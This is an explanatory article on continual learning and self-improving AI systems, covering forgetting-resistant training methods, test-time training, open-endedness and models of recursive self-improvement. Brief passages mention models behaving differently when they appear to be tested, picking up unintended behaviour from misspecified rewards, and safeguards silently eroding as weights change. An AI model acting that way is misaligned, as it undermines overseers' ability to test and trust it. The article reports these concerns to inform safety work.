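Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, argues that a continual learning system must collect its own training data from new experience, identify the problem it is trying to solve and absorb what it learns without overwriting older knowledge. No public system does all of this. *Continual Learning Exam*, a large test of agents in office work released in October 2026, still describes continual learning as a key challenge for current agents.

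Douglas was partly right by a looser standard. Cursor updates a commercial model many times a week based on how people use it, and small companies can buy a similar service. But these systems learn from users' reactions to one kind of work, and engineers control the learning and design the rewards. With less than a month of 2026 left, the prediction looks wrong for general-purpose models. This judgement covers only public systems, since a laboratory could have made more progress privately.

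### Why developers keep weights frozen

Cursor has shown that a company can update a deployed model every few hours. The developers of leading general-purpose models don't do this, partly but not only because it is technically difficult.

Safety testing is another, since old test results may not hold once the weights change. A five-hour cycle produces up to 34 versions a week. Cursor runs automatic tests on each version before releasing it, according to *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*. These tests should catch a sudden drop in coding ability, but it would be much harder to fully investigate, for each version, whether the model could help with a cyberattack or whether it behaves differently when it appears to be in a test.

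Changing one behavior in a model can also weaken a safeguard that seems unrelated. The post *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* asks which of today's safety techniques would become less effective as agents learn more after release, a question nobody can fully answer yet. The researchers who ran the self-editing experiment recommend that a person approve every model produced this way, and Trajectory's founders also say people must stay in control of retraining.

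Malicious users are another problem. Well-meaning users could also do damage, because enough updates on their requests would gradually wear away the original training. A model can also pick up bad behaviour that nobody intended because the reward doesn't measure quite the right thing, as Composer's broken commands show.

Mistakes in a model's weights are harder to undo than mistakes in its notes. The usual remedy is to restore an earlier version of the model, which also discards anything useful it has learned since.

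A developer could limit the damage by giving each user a separate copy of the model, but the copies would diverge as they learned. With a million users, the developer would have a million slightly different models to test, and an engineer investigating a dangerous answer from one copy might not be able to reproduce it in another. Useful lessons would also be harder to share than notes, which one user can send to another as a file, because there is no equally simple way to move a single lesson between two sets of weights that have changed differently.

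When all customers share one copy of a model, they can all benefit from what it learns from each of them, but one bad update can harm them all. The model might also reveal to one customer what it learned from another's confidential documents. Customer-specific fine-tuning partly avoids these problems by freezing the shared weights and keeping each customer's changes in a small add-on, which the developer can test separately or remove.

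## Methods for updating a model's weights without losing what it knows

Developers would have less reason to freeze a model's weights if training could add new knowledge without damaging existing knowledge. Ordinary training can't guarantee this, because it changes the same weights that store that knowledge.

### How new training overwrites old abilities

A toy network has only two weights, a and b. It multiplies its first input by a and its second by b, then adds the results. In the old task, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2, so the network gets it right when both weights are 1. In the new task, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is again 2, but with those weights the network answers 1.

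Training moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error on the new task. The second input is 0, so the weight b has no effect on the answer, and training changes only a.

| | a | b | Answer to new task | Answer to old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After one step | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| After many steps | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each training step improves the new answer and worsens the old one by the same amount. The training program can't detect the damage because the old task is no longer in the training data. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, defines catastrophic forgetting as this kind of sharp decline on earlier tasks.

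The network could have handled both tasks, though, since both answers are right when a is 2 and b is 0. Training on the new task alone does not favour that solution over ones that get only the new task right.

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes examples of old tasks into the new training data. In the two-weight network, training on both tasks together leads to the solution that works for both. But the developer has to keep the old data. Chen and colleagues note that this takes up storage and can raise privacy problems. The amount of old data to replay also grows as the model learns more.

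Elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, doesn't need the old data. It estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and penalises changes to the important ones. In this example, both weights matter equally. If the penalty counts as much as the error on the new task, training stops with a at 1.5 and b at 1, and both answers are off by 0.5. The standard version treats each weight separately, so it penalises raising a while lowering b even when the old answer would stay the same.

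### When a network stops being able to learn

A network that trains on one task after another for long enough can also get worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, a *Nature* paper that helped revive interest in the field. They trained an image network to tell two kinds of object apart, then another two, and so on. In a 2023 preprint of the work, accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network. They tested the network on the pair it had just learned, so forgetting can't explain the drop.

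Part of the cause is that some units in the network come to output zero for every input, so they have no effect on the error and training never changes them. Other units become near copies of one another, and some weights grow so large that a normal training step barely alters them.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds occasional random resets to ordinary training. The training program keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the network's output, and it periodically gives one of the least useful units new random incoming weights. It sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the unit doesn't affect the output at first, and it doesn't reset the unit again for a while, which gives it time to become useful. With this change, the network kept learning new pairs well throughout the sequence.

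Continual backpropagation preserves a network's ability to learn but doesn't protect old knowledge, and it could reset a unit that an old task still uses. The experiments used image classifiers and simulated robots, so they don't show how quickly a large language model would lose plasticity. More recent work on language models has focused on forgetting.

### Changing only a few memory slots

Suppose the two-weight network had a third weight, whose input is 1 in the new task and 0 in the old one. Training could then fix the new answer without affecting the old one by raising only that weight from 0 to 1. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried to give a language model many such weights.

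Lin and colleagues started with a model of 1.3 billion weights and replaced one of its feedforward layers with a table of a million memory slots. Feedforward layers hold much of a transformer's factual knowledge, and they ordinarily use all their weights to process every token. With the table, the model instead performs four lookups for each token, and each lookup retrieves only the 32 slots that best match what the model is processing.

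Training every slot that the new text uses still causes forgetting, because some slots help with grammar or other things that nearly all text needs. So the method ranks the slots before each update:

score = slot's share of lookups in the new text × log(1,001 ÷ (background batches that use the slot + 1))

The background is 1,000 batches of general web text. If a slot appears in all of them, the logarithm is log(1), or 0, so the slot scores zero however often the new text uses it. If it appears in only nine, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots (500 in the main experiment).

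Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, training on paraphrases of each fact before moving on to the next. Its score on questions about those facts rose above 0.7 out of 1, compared with 0.36 for ordinary models trained so gently that they hardly changed. They measured forgetting with NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Scores there fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse method. In another test, the model read 1,824 passages from Wikipedia. It learned about equally well with all three methods, and again forgot much less with the sparse method.

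Part of the gap depends on the training rule. Lin and colleagues used plain gradient descent for the sparse method and a more elaborate rule, AdamW, for the other two, because each method learned best that way. With plain gradient descent, LoRA lost only about a third of its NaturalQuestions score, but it scored just 0.58 on the new facts. The sparse method still looks better, though by a smaller margin than in the headline figures. The ordinary model also scored only about 0.14 on NaturalQuestions before it learned any new facts, so it had little knowledge to lose.

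The original method requires a model with a built-in memory table. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that have finished their main training and also reports fast learning with minimal forgetting on two sets of factual questions. Lin and colleagues hope to use sparse updates for skills such as coding, where looking up stored text helps less than it does for facts, but they haven't tested this.

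### Training a model on its own answers

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to copy an expert's answers word for word. This pushes it towards wording and reasoning it would rarely produce itself, and the resulting large changes can damage unrelated abilities. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the model learns from its own answers instead. The same model acts as both a student, which sees only the question, and a teacher, which also sees an expert's worked answer.

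The student answers the question first. For each token of that answer, the training program compares the probabilities the student assigned to possible next tokens with those the teacher assigns at the same point. It then adjusts the student's weights to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. For example, if the task is to choose the right software tool, and the student gives the correct tool a probability of 20% while the teacher gives it 90%, training will raise the student's probability. The student's probabilities change little where the two already agree. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, so the teacher improves too.

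The quantity that training reduces is the average, over the student's own answers, of:

log(probability the student gives the answer ÷ probability the teacher gives it)

(Shenfeld and colleagues derive the method from this formula, but found that measuring the gap in the other direction worked better in practice.)

This works only if the worked example makes the teacher much better without making it very different from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this on the tool task with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The model solved 42% of problems without a worked example and all of them with a relevant one. The teacher was also only about half as far from the original model as a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning, by a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

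Shenfeld and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-weight model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions, one after another. With SDFT, the model learned each skill while keeping the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved to the next. SDFT was the only method tested that improved a new skill without a significant loss on six general benchmarks, though the researchers say that some forgetting remains.

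To test new facts, they used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model couldn't have seen during its main training:

| Method | Fully correct answers | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Frozen model given the right article | 91% | 100% |

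An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, without naming a disaster. SDFT's high score suggests that the model could use the facts, not only repeat them. Research also requires that ability, but is much harder than answering these questions.

SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on how well the model learns from an example in its input. On the chemistry questions, SDFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but four percentage points better with 7 billion weights and seven points better with 14 billion.

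SDFT has trouble with larger changes in behaviour, such as teaching a non-reasoning model to reason step by step. It also needs a good worked example for every question. An AI system's own discovery might serve as one, but Shenfeld and colleagues used expert answers and left noisier material to future work.

Later results support SDFT only in part. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, self-distillation kept what the model had learned in earlier subjects but damaged its knowledge of unchanged facts. *iSDFT* (September 2026) calls the original method a "maximum-plasticity choice" because it treats the teacher's probabilities as the complete target. The newer version can give the teacher less influence over the target. *Learning without Overwriting* (October 2026), a theoretical paper, finds little difference between self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning when a model learns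 a single task. So the case for SDFT depends mainly on how well it performs over a sequence of tasks.

### Weights that change at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to the transformer's design. The attention layers, which relate each word to earlier ones, adapt immediately to each new input, while the feedforward layers stop changing when training ends. The paper proposes adding layers that change at intermediate speeds.

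This design replaces each feedforward block with a chain of them. As an illustration, one block might update every 100 tokens, the next every 1,000 and the last every 10,000. Each block collects the corrections from the tokens it has just processed, then applies them all at once. The fast blocks pick up new material quickly, while the slow ones keep older material for longer.

If a fast block overwrites something useful, a slower block may still hold it. Training also links the fast blocks' starting values to the slower levels, so the fast blocks can recover the lost knowledge. Behrouz and colleagues argue that this makes important knowledge hard to lose permanently.

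Their full architecture, Hope, combines this chain with a replacement for attention that adjusts its own learning rules as it processes text. A simpler version, Hope-Attention, keeps ordinary attention and can start from an existing model. For the continual learning tests, Behrouz and colleagues converted a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and trained it on another 15 billion tokens.

In one test, models had to sort text into categories while new categories kept arriving. The converted model was more accurate than the other methods tested, including one that put examples in a frozen model's input. In another test, it learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very little written material. An ordinary model working from its input lost much of the first language after encountering the second. With three memory speeds, the converted model did nearly as well as when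 it had only one language to learn.

This is encouraging, but the model learned both languages within one continuous input, and the test doesn't show that it would retain them in a new session. In one version of the design, the faster blocks return to their starting values when the input ends. Behrouz and colleagues trained the full Hope architecture from scratch only at sizes up to 1.3 billion weights.

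### Training on a single unsolved problem

Test-time training comes closest to discovery, because the model's weights change while it searches for a better solution than any known. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) applies this in a system called TTT-Discover. Like AlphaEvolve, the system needs a program that can score any proposed solution, for instance by measuring how fast code runs. Unlike AlphaEvolve, which keeps its language model frozen, TTT-Discover trains the model on its own attempts.

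The model is gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights. In each round it makes 512 attempts, in eight groups of 64, and each group starts from a different earlier solution. The system favours starting points that have led to good results, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. The scoring program checks the attempts, and training then updates a small LoRA add-on. A full run has 50 rounds, or 25,600 attempts, and costs about $500.

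Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score. A discovery needs only one excellent solution, so TTT-Discover gives much more weight to the best attempts. If R is an attempt's score, then:

weight of an attempt = e^(βR) ÷ average of e^(βR) over its group

Suppose three attempts score 1 and a fourth scores 3. With β at 1, the best attempt gets a weight of about 2.8 and the others get about 0.4 each. Training makes attempts with weights above 1 more likely and those below 1 less likely (leaving aside a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started). A larger β gives the best attempt even more weight. The system adjusts β during training because too high a value makes early training unstable and too low a value leaves little to learn from late in the run.

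The table compares the results with the best human solutions and with the best of 25,600 separate attempts by the same model with frozen weights.

| Problem | Best human | Frozen model | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel on an H100 chip (microseconds, lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Same kernel on an A100 chip (lower is better) | 4,532 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| Erdős minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
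| Programming contest on fishing nets (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The kernel carries out a calculation used in AlphaFold. Yuksekgonul and colleagues claim an improvement of more than 15% over the best human version on every type of chip they tested. Their figures support this for three of the four types, but on the B200, running time fell by 12%. The code was faster on all four even though the system measured speed only on H100 chips during training. The organisers of the kernel competition said the approach resembled the best human solutions but was better executed. On a different kernel, TTT-Discover didn't significantly beat the best human entry.

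The frozen model in the table started every attempt from scratch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights. A separate test on the H100 kernel isolates that effect. When the system reused earlier solutions with frozen weights, its best kernel took 2,061 microseconds, and adding weight updates cut that to 1,203. Weight updates without reuse barely helped, at 5,274 microseconds, so learning and search evidently made each other more effective here.

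Weight updates matter less on some other problems. On the overlap problem, the frozen model achieved more than a third of TTT-Discover's improvement over AlphaEvolve's earlier record. On the cell data, a system that evolved its solutions while keeping its weights frozen scored 0.70, almost as high as TTT-Discover. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed that result, cautioned that a better score may not lead to new biological insights.

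None of this shows that the model became a better researcher. Yuksekgonul and colleagues designed the training to solve one problem, "rather than generalize to other problems", and kept the best solution as the product. Their main experiments don't test whether the updated weights help with the next problem. Some of the learning might carry over, since they cite an earlier study in which training on a single maths problem improved a model's performance on others from the same collection. The training might also make the model worse at everything else, but that matters only if someone uses those weights again.

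Anyone can use the solutions TTT-Discover finds, such as a faster kernel. These discoveries accumulate through published results, as people's do, but the experience of finding them does not accumulate.

The system also needs scores that rise gradually, but most attempted proofs fail outright, which gives it little to learn from. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, addressed this by generating easier versions of a problem and training on those first. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), a follow-up to TTT-Discover from October, instead reduces the amount of training by updating only a small model that suggests high-level changes and leaving the much larger model that writes the solutions unchanged.

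### How far the tests go

| Method | What changes | Longest sequence | Largest model | Forgetting measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | A few hundred to 10,000 memory slots per step | 1,000 facts or 1,824 passages | 1.3 billion weights | 11% fall on general questions |
| SDFT | All weights | Three skills | 7 billion (14 billion on one skill) | No significant fall on six benchmarks |
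| Hope-Attention | Feedforward blocks, at different speeds | Two languages, or a series of text categories | 8 billion | First language nearly preserved |
| TTT-Discover | A LoRA add-on | One problem | About 120 billion | None in the main experiments |

In the tests above, the largest model had the shortest sequence, and the longest sequence consisted of trivia. No public experiment has taken a leading general-purpose model through months of varied work and then checked both what it had learned and what it had lost. An agent that completed 50 tasks a day would complete about 9,000 in six months. Some of the information it picked up would be wrong, and some would contradict what it had learned earlier, whereas the tests mostly use clean material chosen in advance.

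Three skills are also far too few to reveal the kind of plasticity loss that Dohare and colleagues saw over 2,000 tasks, so a method could pass every test in the table and still leave a model that gradually becomes less able to learn.

Small losses could add up too. If the sparse model lost another 11% of its remaining score on general questions with every further 1,000 facts, it would have only 31% of its original score after 10,000 facts. The losses might level off well before that, but nobody has run the test long enough to find out.

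### Whether existing methods will scale

Some writers on AI safety believe there is a "continual learning overhang", meaning that the necessary techniques may already exist and a laboratory that combined them at large scale could suddenly improve its models. Language models lack a reliable way to move what they learn from their input into their weights, and SDFT was built to provide one. Developers may not have to start again with a new model, since they can add memory layers or Hope's blocks to an existing one.

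The best evidence for this is that SDFT's advantage grew with model size. If the trend continued, the method would work much better on leading models than on the small ones in the study. But the comparison covered only three sizes and measured how well each model learned chemistry, not how much it forgot. It suggests that larger models will be easier to teach, but doesn't show whether they will keep more of what they know.

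The opposing argument is that learning new things and keeping old ones inevitably conflict in a general-purpose model. Lin and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental, because restricting how much a model changes reduces forgetting but also limits learning. Their method reduces the trade-off but does not eliminate it. *Learning without Overwriting* likewise derives a trade-off between accuracy on a single task and the ability to retain earlier knowledge. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* finds that the balance between learning and forgetting depends on the task, which would make it hard to choose one setting for a general-purpose model.

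A general-purpose model also has too many abilities to list, so a developer can protect only a sample of them. When Lin and colleagues ranked memory slots against the trivia questions instead of general web text, the model forgot significantly more. An ability missing from the background sample, such as a safeguard the model rarely uses, could disappear without anyone noticing.

Chen and colleagues note that methods that isolate each task in its own weights cause very little forgetting, but can make it harder for a model to apply what it learned from one task to another. That would be a serious drawback in research, where new ideas often come from combining old ones.

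In the two-weight network, one pair of weights solved both tasks, so learning a new task need not mean losing an old one. A model with hundreds of billions of weights probably has room for a great deal of new knowledge too. The difficulty is finding weights that suit both old and new knowledge without retraining the model on everything it has learned. The overhang argument seems fairly plausible for a model that specialises in one kind of work, where a developer can test most of what matters. For a general-purpose model, it is still mostly an extrapolation from small experiments.

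## Whether continual learning could sustain open-ended discovery

Continual learning would remove only one obstacle to lasting discovery. A model that kept everything it learned could still exhaust the problems in its field, or go on producing results that nobody can use.

### When discovery counts as open-ended

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer who sees a system's results one at a time and tries to predict later ones. The system is open-ended if its results are both novel and learnable for that observer.

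Let error(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting result number T after seeing the first t results. The two conditions are then:

novelty: for any t and any later result T, some result T′ after T has error(t, T′) > error(t, T)

learnability: for any result T, error(t′, T) < error(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T

Open-ended discovery always has something more surprising to come, but studying the earlier results always helps. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who reads another laboratory's papers. Someone who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but learning each theory makes the next easier to follow.

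A television that shows random noise fails this test because it stops being novel. Once the viewer has learned how often each shade appears, no picture is more surprising on average than any other. If somebody keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the system is novel but not learnable, because the old channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

A program that has solved every puzzle in its collection fails too, because it produces nothing new. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world, had 25 billion task variants to practise on, but its novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues therefore call it open-ended only over about that period. POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, would stop producing anything new once its agents could cross every possible terrain.

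By the same reasoning, they argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset can't be open-ended for an observer who has learned to model that data. But they allow that a frozen model could in principle use its input to keep combining ideas in new ways, provided that something outside it checks the results. One of their examples is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and builds a library of tested skills without changing any weights.

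Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs isn't open-ended to a mouse, which can't learn from it, or to an alien who knows everything about flight and would find none of the designs new. An AI system could therefore stop being open-ended for people while it was still making discoveries, if nobody could follow them any more. Hughes and colleagues describe a small version of this with AlphaZero, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level. At some point in its training, its style becomes so unusual that an average player can no longer learn from it.

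### Four channels

Self-sustaining acceleration requires (λ/β) × e × c to exceed 1. As a reminder, λ reflects duplicated work, β reflects rising difficulty, c is the effect of better methods on capability, and e is the effect of capability on research effort. Continual learning could affect discovery through four channels, and one of them doesn't change this product at all:

| Possible effect of continual learning | Term most affected |
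|---|---|
| The system can solve harder problems | e |
| A finding improves later work sooner | None, only the length of each round |
| Copies share what each has learned | λ |
| The system keeps know-how that is hard to write down | c |

The matching is rough because a system that keeps more know-how may also solve harder problems. None of the four makes the remaining problems themselves easier, so β would probably change much less.

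A system that learned from weeks of failed attempts might solve problems that a frozen model can't. If it took over work that only people can do now, each gain in capability would add more to research effort. However, a one-time expansion in the range of work it can do would raise research effort only once. To raise e, that range would have to keep growing as the system's capability grew.

Sharing matters because copies of a model tend to repeat one another's work. If a problem has 100 plausible approaches and ten copies each try ten at random, together they will test only about 65 different ones. If each copy had immediate access to a record of what the others had tried, the same 100 trials would cover all 100 approaches. A shared list of failed attempts could prevent the repetition as well as weight updates could, so weight updates would help mainly with lessons that can't be captured in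 a list.

Working together also has drawbacks. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) cites philosopher Toby Ord's analysis of OpenAI's results on a computer-security benchmark. Ord estimated that four agents used about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same score, and that sixteen used about twice as many again.

Weight updates may help most with know-how that is hard to write down. Someone who has trained many models can often tell early that a run will fail, without being able to explain why. If a system retained such judgement, more of each advance would carry over into the next round of research. But the judgement would also have to survive the move to a new model, and today's small add-ons can't.

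### Speed and strength

Updating a model every week instead of every six months could make self-improvement much more powerful, depending on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

Suppose each improvement leads to another one 60% as large in the following round. (The 60% is invented for illustration and isn't an estimate.) If the first improvement counts as 1, the total is:

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

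About 95% of this gain arrives within two and a half years with six-month rounds, or within five weeks with weekly rounds, but progress levels off at the same total either way. Raising the return from 60% to 80% would double that total to 5, even with six-month rounds.

When each improvement leads to a larger one, the length of a round strongly affects how fast improvements grow. If each were 10% larger than the last, the latest improvement after a year of six-month rounds would be 1.21 times the size of the first. After a year of weekly rounds, it would be about 142 times the size. Faster learning would therefore make a self-sustaining process grow much faster, but it wouldn't be enough to make a process self-sustaining.

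Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion with a fuller model. It compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

The gain, a, is how strongly better AI could raise the productivity of AI research if nothing got in the way. The fraction χ (chi) is how much of that gain survives testing and reaches the next system. The hardness, σ (sigma), is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

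Hiring more researchers or buying more chips doesn't change R in this model, because the extra effort also uses up the easier results sooner. The delay between an improvement and its effect on later research doesn't change R either. Above the threshold, though, the delay limits how fast an improvement can grow, because it can grow at most R-fold per cycle, however much research a laboratory does.

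Burtsev also shows how a period of acceleration could end. As a research approach nears its limits, hardness rises until it outweighs the gain. In one scenario, R starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 a fifth of the way to the limit, and falls back to roughly 0.75 by the halfway point. A new approach with a higher limit could then start another acceleration.

Feedback can save a lot of time even if it never reaches the threshold. In Burtsev's scenario without feedback, going from 50% to 80% of the limit takes 72 years. Weak feedback, with R below 1 throughout, cuts this to about 53 years. Burtsev chose the values for the gain, the hardness and the fraction that survives to show how the model behaves, since nobody has measured them.

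The model also covers several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose each improvement at one of two laboratories leads to further improvement 0.7 times as large there and 0.4 times as large at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone, but the combined return is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. Sharing what AI systems learn could therefore push a field over the threshold without any company seeing signs of it in its own research.

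In these terms, continual learning would mostly shorten the delay and might raise χ, because fewer lessons would be lost between systems. The two effects could conflict. Burtsev notes that human review and experimental capacity can become bottlenecks as work grows. A laboratory that updated its model every few hours might have to reject or postpone many promising changes because it couldn't test them in time.

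### Whether each improvement makes the next one cheaper

Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposes a stricter test of self-improvement. A system shows positive recursive gain if it helps build a new version that is better at making improvements. The new version must need less work to make an improvement of similar size, or make a bigger improvement on the same budget. Recursive self-improvement requires this to happen generation after generation.

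A good memory isn't enough to pass the test. In one of Sunehag's examples, a system must determine whether a growing string of ones and zeros contains an odd or even number of ones. If it starts over each time, a string of n digits takes n + 1 steps. If it stores its last answer and its place in the string, each new digit takes two steps. Over 100 digits, memory reduces the total from 5,150 steps to 200. But the hundredth digit still takes as many steps as the tenth, so the system has become no better at improving itself.

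Even a system that passes the test can't forever reduce the number of steps it needs to make the same size of improvement. If the improvement takes 1,000 steps at first and each generation saves at least one, there can be at most 999 savings. After that, the system has to find larger improvements.

Progress can also speed up without any recursive gain. Suppose one improvement takes 100 hours of human work and 1,000 hours of computing, and the next takes 50 hours of human work and 5,000 of computing. If people's time is the bottleneck, the second is finished faster despite needing five times as much computing. So a faster pace of AI development isn't good evidence that AI systems are getting better at improving AI.

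Sunehag uses the term "grind" for success achieved through quantity of work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, took roughly 10,000 agents and about 130 billion output tokens. Such work makes later discoveries easier only if it yields ideas that people or AI systems can reuse with less effort.

### An apple-picker that grows taller

The apple-picking model, in which a robot can reach only the low apples, predicts a burst of progress whenever a taller robot arrives. Cunningham and Shetty also sketch a version in which the robot eats the apples and grows. The process sustains itself if:

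apples per metre near the top of its reach × metres of growth per apple > 1

Suppose each apple adds 2 centimetres to the robot's reach. The tree has 60 apples per metre up to a height of 3 metres, and 30 per metre above that. The product of reach added per apple and apples per metre is 1.2 in the lower part and 0.6 in the upper part. A better model then raises the robot's reach from 1 metre to 1.5, and in each round the robot picks everything newly within reach.

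| Round | New apples | Reach afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2.1 m |
| 2 | 36 | 2.8 m |
| 3 | 43 | 3.7 m |
| 4 | 31 | 4.3 m |
| 5 | 19 | 4.7 m |
| 6 | 11 | 4.9 m |

The robot's reach never gets past about 5.25 metres. Its growth looks like a self-sustaining acceleration for three rounds, but once the robot enters the sparser part of the tree, each round adds less than the one before.

A stretch of trunk without apples would stop the robot even sooner, no matter how many apples grew above it. People could help it past the gap by picking some of the higher apples themselves, much as new human methods helped Prime Intellect's agents set their speedrun record.

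In this model, a frozen system doesn't improve until its developers release a new version. Continual learning would let it improve while it works, but wouldn't increase the number of discoveries there are to make. Cunningham and Shetty describe the model as a proof of concept, and nobody has measured how densely discoveries are spaced in a real field.

### Why a fixed model may not be enough

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue that learning can never be finished. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. They founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience, and they call training on synthetic data "a big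 mistake".

More computing power might not solve the problem because, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, it also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which leaves more to explain. The paper also describes a rival view, based on the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, that training on enough varied simulations could converge on the process that generates reality, and the agent would then cope with the real world without further learning.

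The big world hypothesis has an obvious appeal for research, because no training set contains a result that nobody has found yet. The hypothesis implies that something has to be updated, but that could be a file of notes instead of the weights, since a frozen model can read about a new result.

Continual learning is difficult for an agent that is too small to model the whole world, because the agent has to keep deciding what to forget. Hughes and colleagues describe a person who reads harder and harder Wikipedia articles until their memory is full. Once the reader forgets what a derivative is, the article on the chain rule becomes harder to follow, and the sequence of articles is no longer learnable. Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, although the published method doesn't protect old knowledge.

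*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes a design based on how animals and people learn, with one system that learns by observing and another that learns by acting. Observation works well on large amounts of data but can't separate causes from coincidences. Acting can, but it takes a great many attempts. A third part, System M, decides what to pay attention to and when to switch between the other two. Engineers make most of those decisions today, when they choose the training data and retrain a model that has stopped working well.

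System M would be fixed during an agent's lifetime. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* explains that developers would improve it by simulating millions of lifetimes and favouring agents that learned quickly in unpredictable surroundings. This would need realistic simulators that run faster than real time. It is also hard to reconcile with Sutton and Javed's view that the world is too big to simulate. A possible answer is that an agent would learn how to learn from the simulations and learn facts from real experience. That seems reasonable but still needs testing.

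### Experiments with self-improving systems

Several groups have built systems that are meant to keep improving themselves. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a simple coding agent that could rewrite its own program. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so this system tests each change instead.

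In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent studies records of its failures, proposes one new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The language model's weights stayed frozen. The agents mainly improved their tools, for instance so they could view part of a file instead of all of it, and their working methods, such as making several attempts and picking the best.

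The improvements also helped other language models, although by very different amounts:

| Language model | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used during the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

A control experiment gives some evidence that earlier improvements helped produce later ones. Gains came early and tapered off quickly when the original agent made all the changes, but continued for longer when improved agents made them. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the gains would have continued in a longer run.

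People also designed the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the system couldn't change either. Later projects have tried to loosen such limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a July 2026 survey, describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, not only by its own score. *Hyperagents* (2026) goes further and lets the system rewrite the procedure that generates its improvements.

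An improved agent isn't necessarily better at improving agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) checked this with an "ignition test", which is close to Sunehag's idea of recursive gain. It compared new improvement runs led by an agent discovered through self-improvement with runs led by the original human-designed agent. The discovered agent's runs got close to their final scores after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the original agent's. With only three runs for each agent, the researchers called the result inconclusive. Even a clear result of this kind would mostly show that the new agent works faster, not that it can achieve greater improvements.

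*CoEvoBench* (2026) found that the gains shrink quickly. In most runs, most of the improvement came from the first new version of a system, and later rounds added little. The longest run produced 16 versions. After some quick early gains, it went through a long stretch in which only two versions beat the previous best.

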